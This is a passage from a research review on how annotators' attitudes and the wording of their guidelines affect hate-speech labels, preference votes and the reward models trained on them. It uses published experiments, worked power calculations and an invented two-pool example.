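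Participants again inferred stances that the vague sentences didn't state, but they mostly inferred the same ones. About 85% of answers to these sentences attributed a stance to the party when its name was visible, and about 80% did when an "X" replaced the name. For the sentence about immigrants crossing the border, however, participants tended to see no stance when the party was hidden and opposition to immigration when it was named. They seem to have used what they knew about the party rather than their own opinion of immigration.

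Everyone in this experiment answered the same question, so it doesn't test the effect of instructions. The four argument guidelines don't quite test it either, because all four were written rules and nobody was simply asked for an opinion. A literature search found no experiment that randomly assigns annotators to open or strict instructions and also measures their attitudes. One may exist, but for now the evidence for the claim is indirect.

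### Simulated annotators

Researchers can fill the gap cheaply with language models. They can describe a person in the prompt, ask the model to label a text as that person would, and repeat this for thousands of invented annotators under any instructions.

Heineking (2024), in *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction*, approximated this with a model because he lacked the resources for a large study with human annotators. He had the model take on different demographic profiles and judge whether passages of fan fiction needed a warning about abuse. One prompt asked for a subjective judgment about abuse in general. Another asked for one about a specific type, such as emotional abuse. The last also named a specific type, but it listed examples and discouraged subjectivity.

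The simulated annotators agreed with each other most under the last prompt. They also agreed more when the subjective prompt named a specific type of abuse than when it didn't, so specificity increases agreement even without a request to be objective. The three-prompt experiment with human annotators didn't include a subjective prompt that named a type of abuse. These results are only about agreement and don't show whether the slope on any simulated trait changed.

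The slope could in principle be measured, because the effects of such profiles are fairly stable. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2024) gave two small language models 1,000 short descriptions of people, including an Auckland retiree who enjoys Sunday barbecues with her neighbors, and had the models label 571 of the posts that Sap and colleagues had used. The labels varied much more across descriptions than across repeated runs without them. When the researchers reran selected descriptions 30 times each, the descriptions ranked in almost the same order by how closely their labels matched those of the human majority.

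However, stable effects don't necessarily match human ones. For one of the two models, adding the descriptions generally made its labels less like the human majority's.

Simulations also have a more basic problem as a test of this claim. A model receives both the profile and the guidelines as text in a prompt, so if the profile matters less when the guidelines get longer, that could reflect how the model weighs one part of its prompt against another. A person who has held strong views about free speech for years doesn't get them from a prompt, so longer guidelines might not weaken their influence in the same way.

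In nearly every comparison in the media bias experiment, changing the concept shifted the models' ratings more than people's, usually 1.3 to 4 times as much. Wessel and colleagues suspect that people partly fall back on their everyday idea of bias whatever the definition says, whereas models follow the wording more literally. If so, simulations will tend to exaggerate how far strict instructions displace annotators' own views. Two of the four models were small and the other two are no longer recent, so newer ones might behave differently. Simulations could still help researchers find the posts where an interaction is most likely before paying people to label them.

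### How many annotators the test needs

Part of the reason nobody seems to have run the experiment may be its size. Divide annotators into two equal camps, such as supporters and opponents of free speech, and suppose that within each camp the percentage of posts people flag has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If all $N$ annotators get open instructions, the standard error of the gap between the camps is

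$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}} = \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

To test the interaction, researchers have to spread the same people over two sets of instructions, which leaves four groups of $N/4$. They then subtract the gap under tight instructions from the gap under open ones, and the standard error of the result is

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}} = \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

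With the same number of people, the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the original gap. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting an interaction as large as the original gap takes four times the sample. That is the easiest case, in which tight instructions eliminate the gap. If they only halve it, the interaction is half as large and researchers need sixteen times the original sample.

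How bad this is depends on the size of the original gap. The estimates below show roughly how many annotators are needed for an 80% chance of a significant result, based on two of the correlations that Sap and colleagues found under open questions. They assume that labels are equally noisy under both sets of instructions.

| Link under open instructions | To detect the link | To detect that it disappears | To detect that it halves |
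|---|---|---|---|
| **Racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts as racist (0.57)** | 16 | 65 | 260 |
| **Conservative politics and ratings of swearing as offensive (0.17)** | 260 | 1,050 | 4,200 |

So the experiment is feasible for the strongest attitudes and the most relevant posts. The larger of Sap's two studies had more than enough annotators to test whether guidelines halve the effect of racist beliefs. The number of annotators needed rises quickly as the link between attitudes and labels weakens.

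Most existing experiments are too small to answer this question. Röttger's opinion and guidelines groups had 40 people in total. Even if he had measured their attitudes, he could have reliably detected a change in the gap between two attitude groups only if it was at least about 1.8 standard deviations. That is larger than any effect in the table, so he could have missed an effect disappearing completely. Wessel and colleagues calculated that they needed 342 participants, but they assumed a medium-sized interaction (0.25 on Cohen's *f*, a standard measure of effect size). The largest effect of a definition they found was only about 0.21, and the effect of attitudes on top of that would probably be smaller.

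Collecting more labels from each person averages out slips, but it doesn't remove stable differences between people that are unrelated to the attitude under study.

A study needs fewer annotators if the same people label under both sets of instructions. If their results under the two sets correlate at 0.5, researchers need only a quarter as many people as they would with a separate group for each set. But some annotators may stick to their first answers for consistency, which would make opinions look more resistant to guidelines than they are. A gap of several weeks between rounds would probably reduce this problem.

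Researchers can also compare the slopes on posts that the guidelines clearly settle and posts that they don't. If opinions affect labels only where there is room for judgment, the slope should vanish on the settled posts. A slope that remains on those posts would support the stronger claim that opinions affect labels under any instructions.

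## Do differences in instructions reach preference models?

Training a model on labels could pass on the full effect of the annotators' instructions, or it could weaken that effect, since a model fitted to thousands of labels smooths out much of what individual annotators do. For an AI assistant, the direct test would be to randomly assign annotators different guidelines for comparing replies, train a preference model on each group's choices, and compare the models' scores. The experiments described here cover only parts of that test, mostly with classifiers, a simple game, or language models as annotators.

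### Classifiers trained on five versions of a task

For *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues recruited 917 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one of five versions of a task labeling tweets for hate speech and offensive language. Everyone read the same tutorial and could reopen its definitions at any time. The versions differed only in how the questions were arranged. In each version, three people labeled each of the same 3,000 tweets.

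| Arrangement | "Hate speech" | "Offensive language" |
|---|---|---|
| **Both labels on one screen** | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| **Two screens per tweet, hate speech first** | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| **Two screens per tweet, offensive language first** | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| **All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language** | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| **All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech** | 31.8% | 59.0% |

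Rearranging the questions could raise the share of "hate speech" labels by a quarter, from 26.8% to 33.5%. People who saw both labels on one screen could tick either or both. The researchers suggest that some may have stopped after ticking one, but can't distinguish this from other explanations.

They then trained the language model BERT on the labels from each version and compared the resulting classifiers on 750 other tweets. For offensive language, the classifier trained on one-screen labels agreed less with the other four (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.68 to 0.75) than those four did with each other (0.86 to 0.90). The second range roughly shows how much such classifiers differ for other reasons, so chance probably doesn't explain the gap. The one-screen version had also produced the fewest "offensive" labels, so the classifier seems to have learned something specific to that layout.

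The evidence is weaker for hate speech. The five classifiers agreed at 0.75 to 0.84, and none was an outlier. Comparing classifiers trained on two separate batches of labels from the same version would show how much of their disagreement is due to chance. Training also removed a lot of the variation. The majority labels from the different versions agreed at only 0.48 to 0.60, well below the agreement between the classifiers trained on them.

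Classifiers also did no better on test labels from their own version than on labels from the others, which suggests that they had not each learned a very distinct standard. But Kern and colleagues tested against individual annotators' labels, and the annotators disagreed so much that a shift of a few percentage points could easily go undetected.

The experiment varied the arrangement of the questions but not the guidelines. If arrangement can affect a model, the content of a guideline probably can too, and Balagopalan's models did differ depending on whether they had learned from feature or verdict labels. Kern and colleagues suggest using several arrangements within one project, so that a model doesn't learn the quirks of any single one.

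### From votes to scores

A preference model gives every reply a score. The usual formula, which Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, also use, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of two replies to the same request. The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit people's choices as well as possible. If many people have judged one pair, the best fit is

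$$r_A - r_B = \ln \frac{\text{votes for } A}{\text{votes for } B}$$

Suppose 20 annotators with an open question choose A by 15 votes to 5. The gap in scores is then $\ln 3 = 1.10$. Another 20 annotators have detailed guidelines and choose A by 19 votes to 1, which gives a gap of $\ln 19 = 2.94$. A developer who recorded only the majority choice would see no effect of the guidelines, but the preference model would learn a gap more than two and a half times as large. Guidelines that only raise agreement therefore still strengthen the learned preference. (Developers usually collect one or a few votes per pair. The model then learns from the share of votes across many similar pairs, and roughly the same arithmetic applies.)

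The size of the gap matters because of what happens next. The developer trains the assistant to write replies with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. If $\beta$ is the strength of that penalty and training finds the best balance, the assistant's odds of writing A rather than B become

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}$$

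With $\beta = 1$, the 15–5 vote triples the odds of A, and the 19–1 vote multiplies them by 19. With $\beta = 0.5$, the multipliers are 9 and 361.

Guidelines usually help annotators judge some qualities more than others, so a developer usually can't cancel the effect by increasing $\beta$, which would work if every reward gap grew in the same proportion. Suppose that annotators pick the more accurate of two otherwise similar replies by 15 to 5, a reward gap of 1.10, and the friendlier of two otherwise similar replies by 16 to 4, a gap of 1.39. If the two qualities add up, a friendly reply beats an accurate one by 0.29. Now the company gives annotators instructions for checking facts, and the vote on accuracy rises to 19 to 1. The accurate reply now wins by 1.56. The assistant will learn a different trade-off, even though the annotators don't care more about accuracy and have only become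 better at recognizing it.

The score also doesn't show why a vote was split. A 15–5 result could come from 20 people who would each choose A three times out of four, or from 15 who firmly believe A is better and five who firmly believe the opposite. The preference model learns a gap of 1.10 in both cases.

### What developers ask annotators to do

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, extended Röttger's two approaches to the data that developers use to shape AI assistants. (Röttger was one of the authors.) They added a second choice. Before deciding whether to define a quality such as "helpful", a developer has to decide whether to name any qualities at all or just ask which reply is better. Their examples from early practice fill all four combinations:

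| | Ask for the better output | Name particular qualities |
|---|---|---|
| **Descriptive** | Visitors to a public website compared two chatbots and picked the "better" reply | Anthropic asked for helpful and harmless replies and mostly let annotators decide what that meant |
| **Prescriptive** | OpenAI asked which summary was best but described in detail what makes a summary good | OpenAI gave annotators for WebGPT, a model that answers questions, a video and detailed instructions |

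In one Anthropic project, the researchers wrote, "We do not define what 'harmful' means," because they considered the concept complex and subjective. In another, they hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as worthwhile as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. The WebGPT instructions ranked the criteria for a final decision, including whether an answer contained unsupported claims. DeepMind also used written rules for its chatbot Sparrow.

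Some projects mixed the descriptive and prescriptive approaches. For its LaMDA chatbot, Google wrote detailed safety guidelines based on its AI principles, but it also asked annotators to use their common sense. Kirk and colleagues found an early OpenAI paper that described the evaluation of summaries as subjective and, on the same page, discussed averaging away the "noise" in people's labels. Even when Baidu gave three annotators precise definitions of qualities such as coherence and informativeness, their agreement was low.

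A company can also get its standard into the data without writing it down, by choosing annotators who already share it. When OpenAI recruited annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, one of its four criteria was how closely they agreed with its researchers. Choosing annotators this way can partly replace a guideline, even when the instructions seem to leave the judgment to them.

According to Buyl and colleagues, developers still commonly ask annotators which output is better and typically give them limited instructions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study of this kind, in which 87 people compared replies to their own earlier questions. Only one reply in each pair drew on the person's stored memories. Participants rated which reply they would rather receive on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", and the instructions avoided presenting personalization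 as a good thing.

The open wording mattered there because the researchers wanted to know whether people like personalization. When the model had ordinary instructions for using memories, participants preferred the personalized reply in 38.7% of comparisons and the other reply in 41.9%. Instructions that praised personalization might well have reversed this narrow result, and a preference model trained on the resulting choices would then have learned to reward personalization.

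Developers have also moved part of the labeling to language models, which can apply a long list of written principles cheaply. In Anthropic's published account of one such method, the model receives one principle each time it judges which of two outputs is better, and it sees every principle many times during training. This is literally prescriptive labeling, but it doesn't specify what should happen when two principles conflict.

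### Changing the question in a delivery game

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues varied the instructions they gave people and then learned scores from those people's choices, as a preference model does. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method described above.) Participants compared pairs of short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination.

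All participants learned these values before starting, but they could still compare routes either by the points earned so far or by how good the driver's decisions were. A route that picks up a coin while heading away from the destination does well by the first standard and badly by the second.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three questions, with nine people in each group:

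- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The question about immediate outcomes made people more likely to choose by counting points (p < .05). The question about decision-making made them slightly more likely to choose by judging decisions, but this effect was not significant. The researchers then learned scores from each group's choices, assuming the group had used the standard its question suggested. Both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question did, though the researchers judged this from graphs without a formal test.

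Rewording can also have unintended effects. In a second version of the game, some squares were tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place. The researchers asked ten people, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping they would consider where each route ended up as well as the points it had earned. The question didn't significantly shift choices in that direction, but it did significantly shift them toward judging the quality of decisions.

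Training had a stronger effect than wording. In groups of ten, people who learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback followed that standard much more closely than untrained people (p < .01 for both standards). But instructions that annotators follow well can still make the model worse. The scores learned from people trained to count points led to relatively poor driving, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of working out the game's values from such choices.

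This is useful evidence that instructions can change learned scores when people's values stay the same. But the groups in the wording and training experiments were tiny, and the tests appear to treat each choice, rather than each person, as a separate observation. Participants had no long-held convictions about coins, so the experiment doesn't show how instructions affect attitudes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the different standards largely coincide when people compare single replies from a chatbot, and expect their method to be more useful for tasks with many steps. They also cite earlier work in which people changed their answers when they believed the answers would train an AI system. Telling annotators what their labels are for may therefore affect what a preference model learns.

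### Guidelines for a language model that annotates

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, varied the detail of the guidelines, but their annotator was a language model. It scored chatbot replies from 0 to 9, and the researchers turned those scores into pairs of better and worse replies. They then trained a smaller model on the pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that uses the logistic formula but skips the separate preference model. They compared the results on benchmarks covering areas such as chat, mathematics and coding:

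| How the annotator scored replies | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| **One at a time, no guidelines** | 43.45 |
| **Two together, no guidelines** | 41.47 |
| **Two together, with an explanation** | 41.75 |
| **Two together, general guidelines** | 41.30 |
| **Two together, general guidelines and an explanation** | 41.23 |
| **Two together, detailed guidelines and an explanation** | 40.33 |

The smaller model scored 34.03 before this training, so every method helped a good deal. General guidelines made almost no difference, and detailed ones lowered the average by 0.9 points. The researchers suggest that a checklist narrows what the annotator considers, and recommend short prompts.

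That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Language models wrote the detailed guidelines for each task, so the guidelines may have been poor. Benchmark scores are also a weak test of whether a guideline worked as intended. A company might write a guideline to make its assistant more cautious about medical advice, and consider it a success even if the assistant scored lower on mathematics and chat. He and colleagues didn't measure whether the trained models had taken on the standards in the guidelines.

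The result may not carry over to human annotators either. Detailed guidelines help people partly by increasing agreement among them, which doesn't apply when a single model with a fixed setting does all the labeling. Training has also given the model a fairly stable standard for a good reply, which may already cover much of what a general guideline would add. Röttger's annotators started with no such shared standard.

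People may skip parts of long instructions or tire of checking them. A model receives the full instructions every time, but the researchers suspect that too much text in the prompt made its comparisons worse. In the media bias experiment, changing the definition usually shifted models' ratings more than people's. A guideline that works for one kind of annotator could therefore affect the other much less or much more.

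### Cases that the principles leave open

Buyl and colleagues studied how much judgment written principles leave to annotators, which they call discretion. They took 21 principles from a project called Collective Constitutional AI, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty". For each pair of replies, they had the language model GPT-4o decide which reply followed each principle better, or whether neither did. Every pair then belongs to one of three classes:

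- *Consensus*: at least one principle points to one reply, and none points to the other.
- *Conflict*: two principles point to different replies.
- *Indifference*: no principle points to either reply.

If someone has a headache, "Take an aspirin" may be the more helpful reply, while "See a doctor" better follows a principle about referring people to experts. When principles conflict like this, an annotator has to decide which matters more. If the principles favor neither reply, the choice is left entirely to the annotator.

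The researchers applied this to two public datasets of human choices: the harmlessness part of Anthropic's early data and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. Principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. The rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Indifference also leaves the decision open, so the share of pairs with room for judgment is at least as large as the share with conflicts.

Where there was consensus, the human choice went against it in 28.9% of Anthropic's pairs and 14.4% of the PKU pairs. The researchers call these choices "arbitrary", which seems too harsh. Anthropic's annotators never saw these 21 principles, and the company had mostly let them use their own intuitions. GPT-4o also determined what the principles implied, and its overall preference departed from the consensus in fewer than 1% of pairs, largely because the same model made both judgments. The 28.9% is better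 understood as how often the annotators' intuitions differed from GPT-4o's reading of the principles.

Conflicts are more informative because they show which principles annotators prioritize. When two principles conflicted, the researchers counted how often annotators chose in favor of each. They then gave every principle a weight, using the same logistic formula as a preference model. For example, if "avoid harm" beats "be helpful" in 15 of 20 conflicts, their weights should differ by about 1.10.

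In Anthropic's data, the highest weights went to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom. No principle won every time. The order partly reflects the task, since this part of the dataset was about avoiding harm. Annotators asked to choose the most helpful reply would presumably have ranked "be helpful" higher.

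The PKU data show this effect of the question more directly, because they include separate judgments of which reply was better overall, more helpful, and safer. The researchers compared the resulting rankings of principles by the share of pairs that changed order, which is 0% for identical rankings and 100% for completely reversed ones. The "more helpful" ranking differed from the overall ranking on 25.6% of pairs and the "safer" ranking on 32.1%, each with a standard error of about 4 points.

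The researchers also trained two preference models on each dataset. By the same measure, these models ranked 14% to 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the human annotators. The most popular ready-made preference models, which had also learned from other data, differed on 28% and 36%. So preference models seem to learn much of the annotators' order of priorities, including the part that comes from the question the annotators were asked. In Anthropic's data, the models also went against the consensus less often than people did (about 22% of the time, compared with 28.9%), which suggests that training removed some individual slips.

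These priorities seem to have been lost when the researchers used the preference models to train two language models, Llama-3 8B and Mistral-7B. The trained models' rankings differed from the human ones on 44% to 71% of the pairs of principles, slightly more than before training. If that is right, a company could change its guidelines and see the change in its preference model, but see little of it in its assistant.

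But the test doesn't settle this, because the models were trained to write replies and the researchers then asked them to choose between two. A small model might learn to write more cautiously and still be bad at explaining or recognizing which of two replies is more cautious. Llama went against the consensus in about two thirds of Anthropic's pairs both before and after training, which is worse than chance. That looks more like trouble with the task than a firm set of unusual priorities. Measuring the replies the models wrote would be a better test.

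### Choices that may not express a settled preference

The discussion so far has assumed that an annotator who picks reply A prefers it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue, especially for questions about values. People asked for an opinion will usually give one, even if they had none before. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to some political questions were only weakly related to their earlier answers to the same questions.

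Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish between answers that reflect no opinion, preferences that people construct on the spot, and errors caused by the task itself, such as a misread reply. Someone constructing a preference between a cautious reply and a frank one, for example, may care about both safety and candor and choose based on which she happens to think of first. None of the three is a real difference in values, and the researchers think developers should find out what produced people's choices before deciding how to combine them.

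Their evidence comes from ratings on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, they found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). One person scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, ratings of requests with equivalent meanings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person scored a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

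The researchers examined 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had given clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They attributed 57% of these cases to a lack of any real opinion and 32% to preferences constructed on the spot. Because they had selected the cases for inconsistency, these percentages don't show how often annotators lack opinions in general. Someone with no opinion about a greeting may also still have one about abortion or medical advice.

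A rating scale probably exaggerates the problem for preference models, too. The number 50 has no fixed meaning, and a person might use the scale differently from one day to the next while still preferring the same replies. The two reactor requests may also have meant different things to someone who knows little about reactors. One includes the phrase "ignoring alarms", while the other is about maximizing power output, which could sound like ordinary engineering.

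The most worrying finding in PluriHarms is that less consistent annotators were more lenient. The more consistent half rated requests about 13 points more harmful, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the requests. The researchers infer that unstable judgments make the data more permissive. The scale could explain part of this, though. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 can't contradict herself by 15 points, so strict annotators may look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary. Removing the others would then make the dataset stricter without making it more accurate.

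The best reply to the argument is that a preference model doesn't need settled preferences. Someone who would choose A three times out of four has a weak preference for A, which the formula represents as a small gap of 1.10. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that this is often the right way to treat preferences constructed on the spot, but they object that it doesn't cover people with no preference at all, or answers that change with irrelevant details such as wording.

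Evidence from actual choices supports the reply to some extent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people judged the same pairs of replies again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They favored the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%). If a person chooses her usual favorite with probability $q$ on each occasion, she will make the same choice twice with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

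and 68% implies that $q$ is 0.8. (This ignores ties on the second occasion and assumes that $q$ is the same for every pair.) People who had called a reply "much better" made the same choice 73.9% of the time, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". That is what one would expect if wavering reflects weak preferences, but with so few cases the difference could be chance. The researchers had also selected pairs with large differences between the replies, so choices between more similar replies may be less stable.

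The two objections that Ghafouri and colleagues raise have different consequences for a preference model. Purely random answers pull a gap toward zero but don't reverse it. Suppose people with a real preference would favor reply A by 19 to 1, but 30% of the votes are coin tosses. A then wins 81.5% of the vote on average, and the gap falls from 2.94 to 1.48. This does some damage, because gaps will shrink most on the subjects people have the fewest opinions about, and the model will learn to give those subjects less weight. But more annotators or clearer guidelines can help the developer detect which reply people prefer.

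Adding annotators doesn't correct a bias that many of them share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about stress. They hypothesize, but haven't measured, that annotators who work under strain might come to favor, for example, emotionally intense replies. The wording of instructions could cause the same problem, as it may have done with Balagopalan's feature labels. Everyone on a project usually receives the same instructions, so if a phrase in them leads people to favor longer or more cautious replies, the preference model will learn to favor such replies however many annotators the company hires.

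## What a fixed-pool experiment can attribute to guidelines or to annotators

Suppose a company randomly assigns its old and new guidelines to annotators from one pool, and the share of responses labeled unacceptable is 8 percentage points lower in the group with the new version. If the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the new guidelines caused the drop, because the groups were otherwise alike on average. The result applies to that pool, those responses and those two documents.

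The experiment can't show what share of a model's values comes from guidelines, because it holds other influences constant, including the choice of responses and whatever the model learned in earlier training. It also can't show that annotators don't matter, because the company never changed its annotators and so has no evidence about what different ones would have done.

### Two pools and two sets of instructions

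An invented example shows how much a study can miss by changing only one thing. Annotators in pool A favor strong moderation, and those in pool B care more about free speech. The open instructions ask for an opinion, while the strict ones include detailed guidelines. The table gives the share of responses that annotators label unacceptable:

| | Open instructions | Strict instructions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
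| **Pool A** | 60% | 52% | −8 points |
| **Pool B** | 40% | 48% | +8 points |
| **Equal mix of both** | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| **Gap between pools** | 20 points | 4 points | −16 points |

The strict instructions move the pools in opposite directions, so the average for an equal mix doesn't change. But they remove four fifths of the gap between the pools. Researchers who varied only the instructions or only the pool could reach any of five conclusions:

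| What the researchers compare | What they find | What they might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| **Instructions, in an equal mix** | 50% and 50% | Instructions have no effect |
| **Instructions, in pool A** | 60% and 52% | Strict guidelines make annotators more lenient |
| **Instructions, in pool B** | 40% and 48% | Strict guidelines make annotators harsher |
| **Pools, under open instructions** | 60% and 40% | It matters a lot who the annotators are |
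| **Pools, under strict instructions** | 52% and 48% | It hardly matters who the annotators are |

All five findings are accurate. The conclusions conflict because each one generalizes from part of the data.

A developer who tested only the equal mix might decide that the strict guidelines weren't worth the effort. If annotators from pool A later replaced those from pool B, the share of unacceptable labels would rise from 50% to 60% under the open instructions, but only to 52% under the strict ones.

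The result also depends on recruitment. If pool A supplies a share $w$ of the annotators, the effect of the strict instructions in percentage points is

$$-8w + 8(1-w) = 8 - 16w$$

A mix with 80% from pool A would show a drop of about 5 points, and one with 20% would show a rise of the same size. Two teams running the same experiment on different recruitment platforms could therefore get opposite results, each correct for its own annotators.

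The example also shows why it is hard to assign the guidelines a share of the result. Suppose the company moves from pool B with open instructions (40%) to pool A with strict ones (52%), a rise of 12 points. If it changes the instructions first, they add 8 points and the new annotators add 4, so the guidelines seem responsible for two thirds of the rise. If it changes the annotators first, they add 20 points and the strict instructions then subtract 8. Averaged over the two orders, the guidelines' effect is zero, which seems odd because the strict instructions cut the gap between the pools from 20 points to 4.

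Without an interaction, the order wouldn't matter, but the share would still depend on which pools and guidelines the researchers chose to compare. Two pools with more extreme views would make the annotators look more important.

### Relabeling by the same people or random assignment

Random assignment shows how the instructions change the average label, but not how many individual labels they would change. If 60% of labels are "unacceptable" in one group and 52% in the other, anywhere from 8% to 88% of labels could differ if everyone had labeled under both sets of instructions. At 88%, 48% of labels would change from "unacceptable" to "acceptable" under the second set, and 40% would change the other way. Having the same people label under both sets would show roughly where in this range the true figure lies.

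Some of those changes would have happened anyway, since people sometimes label the same item differently even under the same instructions. A good relabeling study therefore also needs a group that receives the same instructions twice. The new instructions account only for the changes beyond those in this group.

The harder problem is that annotators may remember the guidelines. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, trained four people to label sentences from news articles as subjective or objective. The two who worked in the usual way reported relying less on the written guidelines over time and consulting them mainly for difficult sentences. The researchers point out that these annotators may have absorbed the guidelines during training. If so, taking the document away and asking for their opinions wouldn't restore the judgments they would have made before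 training.

In the example, suppose pool A annotators who begin with the open instructions go from 60% to 52% when they receive the strict ones. Others begin with the strict instructions and rise only from 52% to 55% when they switch to the open ones, because they still have the guidelines in mind. Averaged over both orders, the effect looks like 5.5 points when it is 8. Memory could also exaggerate an effect. Someone who notices that the new version has an extra paragraph about sarcasm may start looking for sarcasm everywhere.

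A sensible compromise is to randomize the order of the instructions and analyze the first round separately. The first round is an ordinary randomized experiment. Annotators haven't yet seen the other instructions, so memory of them can't affect the labels. If both rounds give similar estimates, researchers can combine them for the greater precision of comparing each annotator with themselves. If the estimates differ, the first round is the safer guide for a company that will hire new annotators. A company that plans to revise its guidelines halfway through a project may care more about the effect of switching instructions.

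### When annotators and instructions change together

Comparing one pool under open instructions with a different pool under strict ones does not measure the effect of the guidelines on any annotator. Scores would drop by 12 points from pool A under open instructions to pool B under strict ones, and it would be natural to attribute the drop to the guidelines, but they would rise by 12 points from pool B under open instructions to pool A under strict ones.

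Hou's benchmark for toxic language has this problem on a small scale. The pair who applied criteria and the pair who didn't differed in more than their fields of study:

| | Without criteria | With criteria |
|---|---|---|
| **Field of study** | Marketing; linguistics | Linguistics; linguistics |
| **Training** | None reported | 5 hours each |
| **Time spent labeling** | 4 and 4.5 hours | 7 and 8 hours |
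| **Own confidence, out of 5** | 2 and 3 | 4.5 and 4 |
| **Agreement within the pair (Cohen's kappa)** | 0.52 | 0.75 |

(Cohen's kappa is a version of the measure for two annotators.) The marketing student found much of the African American English in the tweets hard to understand, and one of the trained annotators had studied the dialect. The trained pair also discussed their work as a group. Any of these differences could have raised agreement.

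The linguistics student without criteria agreed with the trained annotators on about 76% of tweets, and the marketing student on about 67%. Both had the same one-line question, so the 9-point gap must come from differences between the two people. With only one person from each background, though, it may have nothing to do with linguistics.

Those figures also suggest that linguists don't automatically apply Hou's standard, since the untrained one departed from it on about a quarter of the tweets. But two untrained linguists might still have agreed closely with each other. Hou would have needed a second linguistics student without criteria to find out.

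Hou's comparison of classifiers has a similar problem. Small classifiers trained on labels that GPT models produced under the criteria matched the trained annotators better (F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect) than classifiers trained on the dataset's original crowd labels (0.73 to 0.74). Hou takes this as strong evidence for prescriptive labeling. But the classifiers also differed in whether language models or people had labeled their training posts, and in where those posts came from (four datasets for the GPT labels, one for the crowd labels). The trained annotators had also used the same criteria as the GPT models.

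The differences are larger in *Annotator in the Loop* (Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues, 2024). Two groups of four people labeled 11,973 news comments for six qualities, including curiosity, compassion and moral outrage. The researchers recruited the annotators through a staffing agency, interviewed them, trained them in three 90-minute sessions, and held weekly meetings. For the five qualities that also appeared in an earlier crowd-labeled dataset, Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.52, compared with 0.27 for the crowd workers. The increase ranged from 0.12 to 0.43 across the five qualities.

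An increase on all five qualities is unlikely to be due to chance, and a team that can afford the whole package has good reason to try it. But the comparison doesn't show which part of the package worked, because the people, selection process, training, discussions, definitions and comments all differed.

The choice of comments alone could have raised agreement. The researchers used a model to find comments that were more likely to contain the qualities being labeled. They found that agreement about compassion or reasoning fell when a batch contained little of that quality, as one would expect from a measure that penalizes rare labels.

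The annotators were also unusually alike. All seven who answered a survey at the end lived in the Minneapolis–Saint Paul area. Six described themselves as liberal and one preferred not to say. People with similar politics may read moral outrage in similar ways with or without meetings. The meetings could also have produced agreement by teaching each group a shared habit.

Two pilot studies by the same team come closer to isolating the effect of the definitions. In each, 40 crowd workers from Prolific labeled just over 200 posts. Alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 in the first study and, after the researchers refined the definitions, from 0.12 to 0.43 in the second. It improved for almost every quality. Because both studies used Prolific workers, better definitions probably explain part of the gain, although the researchers don't say whether they assigned people to the two versions at random.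 Giving the final definitions to new crowd workers, without training or meetings, would have shown how much the rest of the package added.

### Who wrote the guidelines, and who can read them

Even if a well-designed experiment shows that guidelines determine nearly every label, critics can still object that the guidelines came from people with values of their own. Attributing the labels to the guidelines instead of the annotators then only moves the question from the people who apply the rules to the people who wrote them. Ruggeri and colleagues note that different definitions of hate speech reflect specific cultures, and argue against training one model on datasets that share class names but have incompatible guidelines.

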